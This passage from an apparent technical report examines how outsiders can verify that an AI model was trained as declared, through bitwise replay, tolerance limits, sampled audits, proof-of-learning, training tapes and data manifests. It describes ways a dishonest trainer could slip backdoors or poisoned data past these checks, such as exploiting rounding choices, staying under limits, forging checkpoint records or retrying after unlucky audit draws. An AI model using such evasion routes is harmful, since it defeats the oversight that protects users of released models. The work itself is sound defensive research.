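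The Chinese company DeepSeek has made its large-scale training deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic calculations throughout training "with minimal performance overhead", which help with debugging and keep training consistent with later use of the model. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library. It also gave each of a GPU's processors a separate place to store its partial sums, and added the sums in a fixed order. This is good evidence that exact repetition is practical at the largest scale when one company controls all the machines and software.

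### Making different GPUs agree

A verifier may not have the contributor's type of GPU, especially years after a run. Srivastava and colleagues found a way for a trainer and an auditor to get the same weights on different types of GPU. Both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes the extra digits where most of the differences appear.

Rounding alone doesn't guarantee that different GPUs will produce identical results. Suppose the trainer's and auditor's GPUs calculate to four decimal places and round to two. The trainer's GPU gets 0.3451 and rounds it up to 0.35, while the auditor's gets 0.3449 and rounds it down to 0.34. Rounding has turned a difference of 0.0002 into one of 0.01. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

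But the auditor can't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 0.3401, it rounds down to 0.34. An auditor who gets 0.3399 needs to round up to reach the same number, because copying "down" would give 0.33. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its result is close to the midpoint between two rounded values.

With this method, the trainer and auditor got exactly the same weights for every pairing of the three GPU types. The tests covered training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

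The main difficulty is the size of the rounding log, which came to about 18 MB for each GPT-2 training step of 512 tokens, or 35 KB per token. At that rate, the log for Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take up about 39,000 TB, even before accounting for the many more values that a model with 72 billion weights calculates per token. Auditors of GPT-2 had to correct only about 20 values per step, out of roughly 90 million entries, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits, removed all the disagreements in these tests and hardly affected the models' performance, although training took longer.

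The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU could work out which results are borderline and choose how to round them. Twenty borderline results in one step allow about a million combinations, and the trainer could pick any of them. Every combination still comes from the declared data and settings, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor. They leave a full analysis to future work.

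*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by making every machine add in the same order. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company building a network for training AI on other people's computers. Their library, RepOps, replaces the standard operations of a neural network. To multiply two matrices, it calculates many entries of the result in parallel, but adds up the products for each entry one after another. The order is then the same on any GPU, so the results match if the GPUs follow the same rounding standard.

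The table shows how much longer training took with RepOps than with standard software.

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

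On the A100, the slowdown was smaller for the 1-billion-weight Llama than for DistilBERT, partly because larger matrices provide more work that can be done in parallel. Full training of the 8-billion-weight model didn't fit in the GPU's memory, so that test used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, the only kind RepOps supported. Large runs mostly use 16-bit arithmetic, which is much faster on these GPUs, so the slowdown would be greater compared with normal practice.

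More recent work may make 16-bit replay easier. Yang and colleagues worked out the order of operations in cuBLAS by experiment and wrote open software that reproduces its results bit for bit, apart from one bug in cuBLAS. They tested it in 16-bit and 8-bit formats on the H100, GB200 and GB300. Matching NVIDIA's library on a given GPU does not by itself make two GPUs match each other, but it removes one obstacle by showing a verifier what order to follow. They also wrote a checker that can show that two compiled GPU programs will produce the same bits, without running either one. *Detent* (2026) mentions another tool, Hawkeye, in its survey of related work. Hawkeye replays a GPU's matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor, so a verifier may not always need the original type of GPU.

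### Finding the operation in dispute

If honest machines always agree exactly, a mismatch means that someone deviated from the declared training. It doesn't show who, because the auditor could be lying. A judge could settle the dispute by repeating the whole run, but another method takes much less computation.

Suppose a trainer and an auditor start from the same training state, run 92,000 steps and end with different weights.

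1. They compare hashes of their training states at step 46,000. If these match, the disagreement began later. If they don't, it began earlier.
2. Say the hashes match. The two parties then compare step 69,000 and find a mismatch, so the disagreement began between steps 46,000 and 69,000.
3. Every comparison halves the disputed stretch. After 16 comparisons at most two steps are left, and a 17th leaves one.
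4. The parties now agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. A step consists of a fixed sequence of operations, so they compare hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs until they reach the first mismatch.
5. A referee settles the dispute over that operation, if necessary by repeating it.

Srivastava and colleagues search for the disagreement by halving, using a Merkle tree of checkpoints, and stop at the disputed stretch between two checkpoints. Arun and colleagues continue down to a single operation. Hashing the full training state takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, which is too slow to do after every step. Instead of halving strictly, their trainers save perhaps 20 checkpoints during the run and send all 20 hashes at once. Both parties then retrain only the disputed stretch, saving 20 checkpoints within it, and repeat the process.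 For 92,000 steps this takes four rounds, and each party repeats less than 6% of its training.

The referee can often settle a dispute without calculating anything. If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee can look it up in the published model. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle proof shows which value was in the agreed state. The referee has to repeat the operation only if they disagree about its output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

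This procedure lets the referee settle a dispute with little computation, but someone must first repeat the training and find a mismatch. It also needs at least one honest party, because if the trainer and the auditor both lie, the referee will expose one of them and accept the other's false result.

In a decentralized run, the parties could apply the search to a single update. A Covenant-72B update covers 30 steps, so five halvings would find the disputed step. But the contributor would have to answer questions about its work, and may have left the project long ago. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, a trainer who doesn't respond in time fails the audit. That rule is reasonable for a paid service, but it would be a poor way to judge volunteers after a run has ended.

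### Setting a limit on differences

*OVIG*, the scheme in which a committee checks an outside provider's training, doesn't require identical results. Before training starts, the model owner or a calibration service finds out how much results from honest training differ.

1. The calibrator trains honestly for a short time, for example five intervals, and repeats each interval on several types of GPU.
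2. At the end of an interval, there are two slightly different sets of weights, the recorded ones and the repeated ones. The calibrator runs the same batch of data through both and calculates the gradients.
3. It compares the two gradients value by value and sorts the differences by size. Honest runs might, for instance, have half of the differences below 0.001 and 98% below 0.01.
4. It multiplies these figures by a safety factor of 3. The limits in this example become 0.003 for the middle difference and 0.03 for the 98th percentile. There are similar limits at other percentiles and for relative differences.

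The provider then trains, saves its state at regular intervals and commits to the saved states. The committee repeats randomly chosen intervals and rejects the training if the gradients exceed any of the limits. Using many percentiles instead of a single total makes it harder to hide a large change to a few weights among small changes to the rest.

The researchers calibrated the limits on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one type of AMD GPU. In the worst of seven tests, the check wrongly rejected 13 of 3,000 honest steps (0.433%), even without the safety factor. With the safety factor, limits calibrated on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on another. Someone checking a run like Covenant-72B, which changed its data near the end, should therefore recalibrate for the new data.

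The check caught every instance of four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating in lower precision than declared, and slightly altering the input data. For language models, altering the data meant changing one token.

Longer intervals mean fewer saved states. For a run of a million steps, saving a state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. With a five-member committee, checking 1% of the intervals added 3.1% to the computation, checking 5% added 14.3%, and checking 10% added 28.4%. These figures come from fine-tuning 24.9 million weights in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, about 0.03% of the number trained for Covenant-72B. They also leave out calibration.

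### How much a cheat could change within the limit

*OVIG* tests a provider who knows the limits. At each step, this provider calculates a second gradient that pushes the model toward a chosen wrong answer, and adds as much of it as the limits allow. The paper uses test cases where the model was already close to giving the wrong answer. Without limits, 100 manipulated steps changed 86% of the Qwen model's answers. With the limits, the provider could add only about a millionth of the second gradient, and no answers changed. Earlier replay schemes instead limit the overall distance between weights, which was much less effective. Under that kind of limit, with 2,000-step intervals, the same attack changed every answer.

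The small pushes might still add up over a long run. Each replay starts from the provider's saved state, which may already include earlier manipulation, so the provider can push up to the limits again in every interval. In the typical test case, 100 steps within the limits moved the Qwen model about 0.0014% of the way to the wrong answer. If the effect accumulated steadily, changing the answer would take about seven million steps. A Covenant-72B contributor who took part in every round trained for about 186,000 steps.

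That is reassuring, but it extrapolates from 100 steps of one attack, and a better attack might need far fewer. The tests also covered only attempts to change individual answers, not to plant a backdoor with a trigger. Liu and Tsai's experiment with rounded models is a reason for caution, because a few well-chosen edits changed an answer without failing any of their statistical tests.

*OVIG* covers only deviations that visibly change the gradients of the weights being trained. It excludes attacks aimed directly at the optimizer's memory, although altered memory can affect later training steps. The exact method of Arun and colleagues covers this memory because it is part of the state that the parties hash.

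The scheme also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that the limits were calibrated honestly. In a decentralized release, the organizer might set the limits, and loose limits would let more manipulation through. Outsiders would need to repeat the calibration using training they know to be honest.

### Psyche's similarity measures

Nous Research called bitwise checks difficult but not impossible in Psyche, where the contributors' copies of the model already differ slightly. It planned to compare duplicated work using three measures of similarity between updates, but had not yet made this practical.

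Suppose one machine sends values for positions 3, 8, 12 and 20, and the other for positions 3, 8, 12 and 31.

- The Jaccard index divides the number of shared positions by the number of positions that appear in either update. Here it is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. It takes no account of the values, so an attacker could send the right positions with the wrong numbers.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the differences between values. Nous Research warns that an attacker could make changes that cancel out. Absolute differences can't literally cancel, but an attacker could concentrate the permitted total in a few important values.
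- The Hamming distance counts the positions where the updates differ. If the values at the three shared positions are equal, it is 2. A large difference at one position counts no more than a small one.

An attacker would have to satisfy all three measures at once, which is harder than satisfying one. But Nous Research gives no limits or error rates in its announcement, and says that only experiments can show how far an attacker could influence a run through small, repeated changes. *OVIG* has since provided such experiments for fine-tuning, but its limits apply to uncompressed gradients and would need new tests for Psyche's updates.

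### Replaying a large run with mixed hardware

None of these experiments exactly repeated a large decentralized run whose contributors used different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues got matching results on different GPUs, but the largest model they trained from scratch had 23 million weights. RepOps worked only on a single GPU, and its developers left training on several GPUs to future work. The optimizer state for a model the size of Covenant-72B would not fit on any GPU in the *OVIG* tests, the largest of which has 192 GB of memory. Replaying one contributor's steps would therefore require several GPUs, which would also have to combine their results in a fixed order.

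Contributors can use machines that produce different bits for the same step, because the verifier only has to reproduce each update on the kind of machine that made it. The verifier can then combine the logged updates by simple arithmetic. An organizer could approve a few combinations of GPU, driver and software, test that each gives repeatable results, and have contributors record which one they used. A verifier could then rent matching machines if they were still available.

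To make Covenant-72B's updates exactly repeatable, the organizer would also have had to restrict how contributors could change their training scripts, or require each contributor to publish the script it ran.

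## How much of a run must be replayed to catch cheating?

Replaying a whole run takes about as much computing as the run itself, so most verifiers could only replay a sample. A 1% sample will almost certainly expose an organizer who falsified thousands of steps, but it will miss a single false step 99 times out of 100. How well sampling works depends on how many steps a dishonest organizer has to falsify and whether replaying a false step reveals that it is false.

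### The sampling rule

Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability *p*, choosing each one independently. The chance of missing one particular false step is 1 − *p*. The chance of missing two is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance of missing all of *k* false steps is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Share of steps replayed | 1 false step | 10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
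|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For a 95% chance of catching a cheat, *p* has to be about 3/*k*, regardless of the run's length. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested. If an organizer slipped each of those documents into a different batch without declaring it, the verifier would need to replay about 1.2% of the steps. That share stays the same as runs get larger, so the computation required grows with the run. If several documents shared a batch, there would be fewer false steps and the verifier would need to replay a larger share. Replay can't detect poison in the declared data, because that poison makes no step false.

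The formula applies to whatever unit the verifier replays. For Covenant-72B, the natural unit is one update of 30 steps. Replaying 1% of the updates has a 95% chance of including a false step if 300 false steps are spread over 300 updates, but a 10% chance if they are packed into ten.

As in SciCheck, the verifier must draw the sample only after the organizer has committed to the record. The verifier must also be able to recognize a false step when replaying it. If it does so with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ᵏ. If replays are exact, *d* is 1. If the verifier tolerates differences so large that *d* is close to zero, even replaying the entire run won't help.

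### Checking both ends and every join

An organizer who trains honestly and then swaps in another model at the last step has falsified only one step, so replaying a random sample of steps is unlikely to catch the swap. But a verifier can always check the points in the run where a swap is easiest.

At the start of the run, the verifier regenerates the initial weights from their seed. The hash of the state at the end of each recorded stretch must equal the hash at the start of the next. Without this comparison, every stretch could replay perfectly even if the stretches came from different runs. At the end of the run, the verifier compares the published file with the last recorded state and replays the final steps leading to that state.

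A verifier should fully replay any training stages that follow the main run. For Covenant-72B, this would take a manageable amount of compute, because the chat version was trained on 14.8 billion tokens, not many more than the 11 billion in a 1% sample of the main run. The verifier would first need the chat training data.

A swap in the middle of a run is harder to find. In a decentralized run, a verifier can check every round by rebuilding the shared weights from the logged updates, so only the contributors' local training needs to be replayed. When a single trainer reports a series of checkpoints, there are no separate updates to add up. A verifier could instead replay the unusually large jumps between checkpoints, which is the idea behind proof-of-learning.

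### Proof-of-learning

Jia and Yaghini designed proof-of-learning to add little to the cost of training, since trainers commonly save checkpoints anyway. It works as follows.

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. For each step, the trainer also records which data points went into it, a hash of those data, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The trainer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. This stops someone else from copying the record and claiming the model.
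3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, a statistical test compares the numbers in each layer with the stated distribution. If they come from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints. In each epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier replays the intervals with the largest changes.
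5. The verifier accepts an interval if the replayed weights are within a fixed distance of the recorded ones.

The verifier picks the largest changes because honest training tends to move in small steps, while a forger who joins unrelated pieces of training creates a jump. Jia and Yaghini analyzed what it would take to run training backwards from the final weights and tested several other ways of forging a record. They concluded that a forger would have to do at least as much work as an honest trainer.

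Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described forged records that passed the check and took less time to make than honest training. The experiments used small image classifiers trained for up to 78,000 steps. By most measures of distance, the forged records matched their replays more closely than honest records did. Some of the tests assumed a verifier who replayed every full interval, so more replay would not have solved the problem.

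The forger in these tests could choose the training data, and the verifier had no independent copy to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the dataset's integrity would defeat their attack. If an organizer publishes a hash of a public dataset before the run, and the verifier gets the dataset independently, the organizer can't substitute other data later without being detected.

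Several of the researchers behind proof-of-learning re-examined it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that the earlier forgeries depended on settings that the verifier should control. On one dataset, the forgeries stopped working when the checkpoints were ten times closer together and the permitted distance was ten times smaller. But they also made new forgeries that passed under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation.

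They traced the weakness to two assumptions. The first was that a single fixed tolerance could separate honest noise from cheating. Noise varies during training, so a tolerance loose enough for the noisiest honest step is too loose for quieter ones. The second was that if the largest updates were valid, the rest would be too. A forger who knows that the verifier replays the largest updates can influence which ones it will replay.

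Drawing the sample at random after the trainer has committed to the record removes the problem with selection. Fang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that depends on the size of the update. Suppose the recorded and replayed updates both have length 0.01 but point in opposite directions. They differ by 0.02, so a fixed tolerance of 0.1 would accept them. The proposed rule rejects them because the difference exceeds the length of the updates. It stopped every attack known at the time, although two updates up to 60 degrees apart can still pass. *OVIG* instead calibrates its limits on honest training. Bitwise reproducible training avoids the need to choose a limit because the tolerance is zero.

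Looking for suspicious intervals can still save work. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, uses sealed records of the loss and update size as signals of where to concentrate replay. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% when the learning rate was wrong. It raised the time by 38% when the trainer had skipped updates and the signals did not single them out. An organizer who has seen the signals in advance would presumably prefer that kind of cheating.

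### Proving effort and proving an honest history

Jia and Yaghini count a record as forged only if it took less computing than honest training. This suits a dispute over ownership, where a thief gains little if faking the record takes as much computing as training the model. It also suits a project that pays contributors for work. But a dishonest organizer may be willing to use more computing than an honest one. Training on secretly poisoned data takes about as much computing as training on clean data, and the organizer does carry out the training.

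Suppose an organizer runs 100,000 steps and uses undeclared data in ten of them. It can truthfully claim to have done 100,000 steps of training, but not that the declared data produced the model. If it had skipped those ten steps instead, its claim about the amount of training would still be 99.99% right. A few false steps cause only a small error in the claimed amount of training, but even one can lead to a different model.

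Replaying a random sample of steps is therefore much better at showing that the training work was done than at catching a few tampered steps. A trainer who wants to skip even 1% of the work in a 100,000-step run has to fake 1,000 steps, and replaying 1% of the steps will almost certainly catch at least one of them. An organizer who poisoned only ten steps would escape the same check about 90% of the time. Shavit's definition of a good protocol is stricter than Jia and Yaghini's because it also requires catching forgeries that take a lot of compute.

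The claim about effort also assumes, without proof, that someone who already has the final weights can't find a valid-looking training path to them with less effort than training took. Fang and colleagues found no practical way to do this, but showed that ruling it out depends on solving open problems in learning theory. This is another reason for an organizer to post commitments during the run.

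### Repeating portions with several providers

Jia and colleagues consider a client who pays a cloud provider to train a model and worries that the provider will add a backdoor. The client has too little computing power to replay the training, so under the researchers' method, RTTD (short for "Replicate Training To Detect"), other providers repeat portions of it.

1. The client divides the training into sub-runs of, for example, 2,000 steps. One provider carries out all of them.
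2. For some sub-runs, the client also gives the starting weights, data and settings to the other providers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of resulting models behaves. The default measure, called Zest, compares how the models classify partly masked versions of the same inputs.
4. Honest models should behave much alike, while a model with a backdoor should differ from them. The client finds the most tightly grouped distances and tests whether the main provider's model belongs with them.

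In the main experiments, eight of 16 providers were malicious, each with its own backdoor. Over 15 runs with different settings, RTTD classified 239 of 240 providers correctly (99.6%), catching all the malicious ones and wrongly flagging one honest provider. Jia and colleagues also tried and failed to train backdoored models that Zest would not detect. Most of these tests used image classifiers. In a small language test, five providers fine-tuned a model to sort news articles, and RTTD classified all five correctly.

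The 99.6% applies to sub-runs that the client repeats. If one false step is enough to plant the backdoor, the chance that this step falls in a repeated sub-run is *ms*/*T*, where *m* is the number of repeated sub-runs, *s* is the number of steps in each and *T* is the number of steps in the whole run. Repeating five of 45 sub-runs gives a chance of 11%. With *n* providers, repeating these sub-runs adds *ms*(*n* − 1) training steps, plus the computation needed to compare the models. The added steps equal 22% of the original training for three providers and 167% for 16. A single trusted verifier could replay the same five sub-runs with 11% of the original training, so the rest is needed only to avoid having to trust any one provider.

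Jia and colleagues regard the single false step as a worst case, because a model may forget a backdoor planted early unless the provider keeps reinforcing it. A provider who doesn't know when training will end can't easily wait until the last steps to plant a backdoor, but the organizer of a decentralized run has that information. This is another reason to replay the last steps every time.

RTTD doesn't depend on identical results, since honest providers in the experiments used different random seeds, and this would help with decentralized runs. The method might tolerate some missing details of a contributor's private state, though nobody has tested this on a decentralized run. But Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no equivalent for models that generate text. RTTD also needs about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy with its standard test, and it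 assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate. An organizer with several invented identities would break that assumption, so outsiders would have to choose the providers.

Replaying part of a run, even perfectly, tests only that part. When Jia and colleagues started a sub-run from weights that already had a backdoor, RTTD cleared the honest providers who continued training from those weights. That result was correct, but the resulting model could still have the backdoor.

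### Training Witnesses

In the schemes above, the verifier or someone it hires repeats the training. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the trainer's own machines do this during the run. The prover records every step and immediately repeats about 1% of the steps. An outsider then checks the record, called a tape.

1. Before a step, the prover records a short fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's memory and hashes of the batch of data.
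2. After the step, it records the new fingerprint and the new optimizer hash.
3. It derives a random number from these entries, using secret material that changes every time. The number decides whether to repeat the step, so the trainer can't know the answer before committing to the result.
4. To repeat a step, the prover runs the declared training program again from the same state. It compares the fingerprint, the full optimizer memory and one randomly chosen weight.
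5. It signs the entry and links it to the one before.
6. For each released checkpoint, it adds a hash of the file and the values of some randomly chosen weights.

The verifier checks the signatures and the results of the repeated steps, and confirms that each step starts where the previous one ended and that the tape links to the released file. This requires no training, and memory use doesn't grow with the length of the tape. Each step is repeated on the machine that first ran it, so differences between GPU types don't affect the comparison.

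Saving the full state at every step would take a lot of storage. The closest earlier scheme, from Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia's *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning* (2026), also replays steps at random. According to Liu and Sharma, its weakness is that checkpoints and replay place a heavy burden on both the trainer and the verifier. The fingerprint in Training Witnesses avoids most of the storage needed to save full states.

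To make the fingerprint, the prover multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed lists of random numbers and hashes the results. Suppose a row has three weights, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80, and the list is 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the products gives 0.467. If someone raises the first weight by 0.03, the result becomes 0.487 and the fingerprint changes. To keep the result at 0.467, they would have to change at least one other weight. With *l* lists, any change that keeps the results the same must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in every row it touches. A hidden change therefore can't be confined to one or two weights, so the randomly chosen weight is more likely to reveal it.

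For Liu and Sharma's largest model, with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs, training with the prover took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. In a short test on a 100-million-weight model, the training loss was identical to the last bit with and without the prover.

They then tested three ways of misreporting the data: adding undeclared sequences, leaving out declared ones, and replacing declared sequences with undeclared ones. The false steps were spread evenly over the run, and the prover repeated 1% of all steps. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was nearly certain for the amounts of poisoned data that earlier research had found effective. An older method that looks for signs of memorized data could not reliably detect additions.

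They also attacked the fingerprint directly. In a 100-million-weight model, random changes to the weights almost always changed the fingerprint. They then used an optimizer to look for changes that would alter the model's behavior on chosen text without affecting the fingerprint or the model's normal behavior. The fingerprint exposed every reported attempt.

### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer's memory, which the prover compares in full, so each such step has the expected 1% chance of detection. But someone could edit the weights directly without changing that memory. If the edit also leaves the fingerprint unchanged, only the check of one randomly chosen weight can expose it. Suppose the fingerprint uses 103 lists for rows of 2,048 weights, and the edit changes 104 weights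 in a model of two billion. The proven chance of detection is then 1% × 104 / 2,000,000,000, or about one in two billion. Liu and Sharma's experiments suggest that useful edits of this kind are hard to find, but the proof doesn't rule them out. Comparing many more weights at each repeated step would strengthen the guarantee.

If the only swap is at the final step, that step also has at most a 1% chance of being repeated. The released file can match the last entry even if the final step was false, so the prover would have to repeat that step every time.

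The trainer must not be able to start again after an unlucky draw of steps to replay. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. They suggest that a cheater would need about 100 full training runs to succeed by repeated attempts. But the sampling formula gives an average of about 20 attempts for a trainer with 300 false steps, and a trainer with one false step would usually escape detection on the first attempt. Registration is essential, but it would need an exception for honest crashes. Covenant-72B went back to earlier checkpoints during its run, and the verifier would need some way to tell such a restart from an attempt to escape detection.

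The method doesn't guarantee anything about what the starting state contains. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't hide much there because the verifier can inspect it. That is reasonable for weights generated from a known seed, but for a run that starts from another group's model, it conflicts with the evidence that backdoors are hard to find by inspection.

Liu and Sharma's weakest assumption is that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate the sealed program that signs the tape. The program runs on a computer that the trainer controls, and its code is scrambled to hide its secret keys. Parts of the prover share memory with the trainer's own code, and Liu and Sharma describe the protection there as "best-effort". They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to forge a tape, and it failed after eight hours, but they did not commission a professional security audit. An organizer who planned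 to release a backdoored model could spend far more than eight hours trying, and a single success would make every later tape from that program worthless. Their proofs assume a stronger, cryptographic link instead of the scrambled program, but they measured speed using the scrambled program.

The tape can include only a hash of the declared training program, which hides the code from the verifier. The method limits the program's size so that it can't contain large amounts of secret data. A small program could still be harmful, so outsiders checking a release should insist on seeing the code.

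### Contributors who train for many steps alone

Training Witnesses describes one trainer with one unbroken tape. In a run like Covenant-72B, each contributor would need its own tape. Between rounds, the contributor replaces its local weights with the new shared ones, so the end of one round's tape wouldn't match the start of the next. A verifier could link the rounds by rebuilding the shared weights from the update log and checking that every contributor's tape for the round starts from them. The declared program would also have to cover compression and the store of unsent changes. Otherwise, a contributor could train honestly and upload something else.

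The check is less likely to catch contributors who take part only briefly. If the prover repeats 1% of steps, it has a 26% chance of repeating at least one of the 30 steps behind an update. A contributor who falsified all 30 steps in every round would have a 95% chance of being caught after ten rounds, but one who took part in a single round would escape 74% of the time. The operator could raise the rate for newcomers, but this would slow them down.

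The tested models also had at most two billion weights, one thirty-sixth as many as Covenant-72B. Liu and Sharma report that overheads grow fairly predictably with model size, but they measured this only in those models. The prover copies the optimizer's memory out of the GPU at each step, about 582 GB for Covenant-72B. At roughly 40 seconds per step on eight B200 chips, that is about 15 GB per second in total. The machine's connections can handle that rate, but the contributor would need enough system memory to hold the copy.

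Someone other than the organizer would have to build the sealed program and keep its signing keys, because otherwise the organizer could sign a tape for a run that never happened.

Outsiders who don't trust a sealed program could replay whole updates themselves. If contributors published hashes of their private state each round, a public random number could then select 1% of the updates to check. Only the selected contributors would have to upload their full state, about 873 GB each. For the whole Covenant-72B run, outsiders would have to replay about 1,050 updates, which would take eight B200 chips two weeks, and store about 900 TB. If a selected contributor dropped out before uploading its state, nobody could check its update.

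## What can outsiders establish about the data and the starting model?

Replaying an update requires the exact text that the contributor trained on, and few organizers publish it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible. If the data are unpublished, outsiders can still look for traces of them in the weights.

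Most of the available methods test only whether the organizer trained on the declared data and nothing else. People often confuse this with whether the declared data were free of text planted to cause a backdoor, but a release can pass these tests even if its declared data are poisoned.

### Data manifests

A data manifest lists the hash of every training document and the order in which the run used the documents. It is small compared with the data. For Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens, one hash per 2,048-token sequence would take up about 17 GB.

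Suppose an organizer declares a public dataset, adds 250 documents of its own, and lists them in the manifest. Anyone can hash the public documents and compare the results with the manifest. The 250 added documents will have no match, so outsiders will know which ones to ask about. An author can also hash an article and look for it in the manifest, although a copy that differs by a single space has a different hash. For replay, a verifier can use the manifest's order to find which documents made up the batch at any step.

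But the organizer could leave the 250 documents out of the manifest. A false manifest, like an invented series of checkpoints, can consist entirely of valid hashes.

Organizers who can't publish their text because it is copyrighted or contains personal information could publish only its hashes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) suggest in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a trainer might give the verifier hashes of the data and weights, and supply the files only on a secure cluster during the check. If the hashes form a Merkle tree, the organizer can reveal one document and prove that it was in the set without revealing the others. Liu and Sharma record a hash of every batch so that a verifier can check whether particular text was included or left out.

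Even when documents are listed only by their hashes, someone who can guess a document, such as a form letter with a known person's name filled in, can confirm that it is on the list. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this, but it also stops authors from looking up their own work.

### Traces of recent documents

A language model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it and then partly forgets it. Choi and colleagues use this to test whether a checkpoint came from training on the declared text. They define a document's memorization as the model's average loss on held-out documents minus its loss on that document. If the average is 3.20 and the document's loss is 3.05, its memorization is 0.15.

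Researchers trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Pythia models showed the same pattern, more clearly at 1 billion weights than at 70 million, but the effect seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

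Invented checkpoints don't show this peak. Choi and colleagues made some by blending two real checkpoints, and could detect them by testing only 1% of the data. They also joined two separate training runs. The checkpoints after the join lacked the weaker memorization of older data that a genuine run would have left.

The same measurements can set an upper limit on how much declared data a trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much memorization of each held-out document changes between two checkpoints, then finds the level that the lowest tenth of those changes fall below. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so a tenth of them should also fall below that level. If 4% of the declared training documents do, the trainer should have skipped no more than 40% of them, since skipping more would put more than 4% below the level. The true share could be much lower, and a verifier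 would have to replay the training between the checkpoints to confirm that anything was missing. In tests where the trainer skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch of training, the method could distinguish even small omissions from honest training.

Undeclared additions are much harder to detect, because the verifier can't measure memorization of documents it doesn't have. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, the memorization test showed no difference. The weights did move further than usual, and adding 5% computer code to a stretch of web text had a similar effect. But that 5% was about 25 million tokens, roughly sixty times the 400,000 or so in the 250 documents that successfully poisoned Souly and colleagues' largest model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find small additions, backdoors or small direct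 edits to the weights.

To use the test on a decentralized run, a verifier would need frequent checkpoints and a record of which text each round used. Covenant-72B's few published checkpoints are too far apart, but rebuilding the model from the logged updates would give one about every 200 million tokens. Two or three rounds would then match the length of one stretch of the GPT-2 experiment. Gauntlet's check on assigned data uses a similar idea. Choi and colleagues estimate that their tests take 1.3% of the original training computation when they sample 1% of the data. That is slightly more than replaying 1% of the updates would take, but the tests cover every stretch of the run. They tested only models from ordinary training, so it is unclear how well the peaks would survive compression and averaging across contributors.

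### Traces of the training order

Some traces last beyond the end of training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model still reflects the order of the training data in a known run. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone erased and wrote on again.)

1. The tester takes a random sample of training sequences and notes when the run used each one.
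2. The tester measures how probable each sequence is under the model in question.
3. An unrelated model scores the same sequences, and the tester compares the two scores. This corrects for the fact that some text is easy for any model to predict.
4. The tester calculates the correlation between the corrected scores and the training order. A model that came from the run should do slightly better on sequences from later in training.

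If the trainer shuffled the data, any correlation between the order of the training sequences and an unrelated model's performance on them is due to chance, whatever the data contain. The test therefore gives an exact p-value, which is the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 sequences, which is weak evidence, and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

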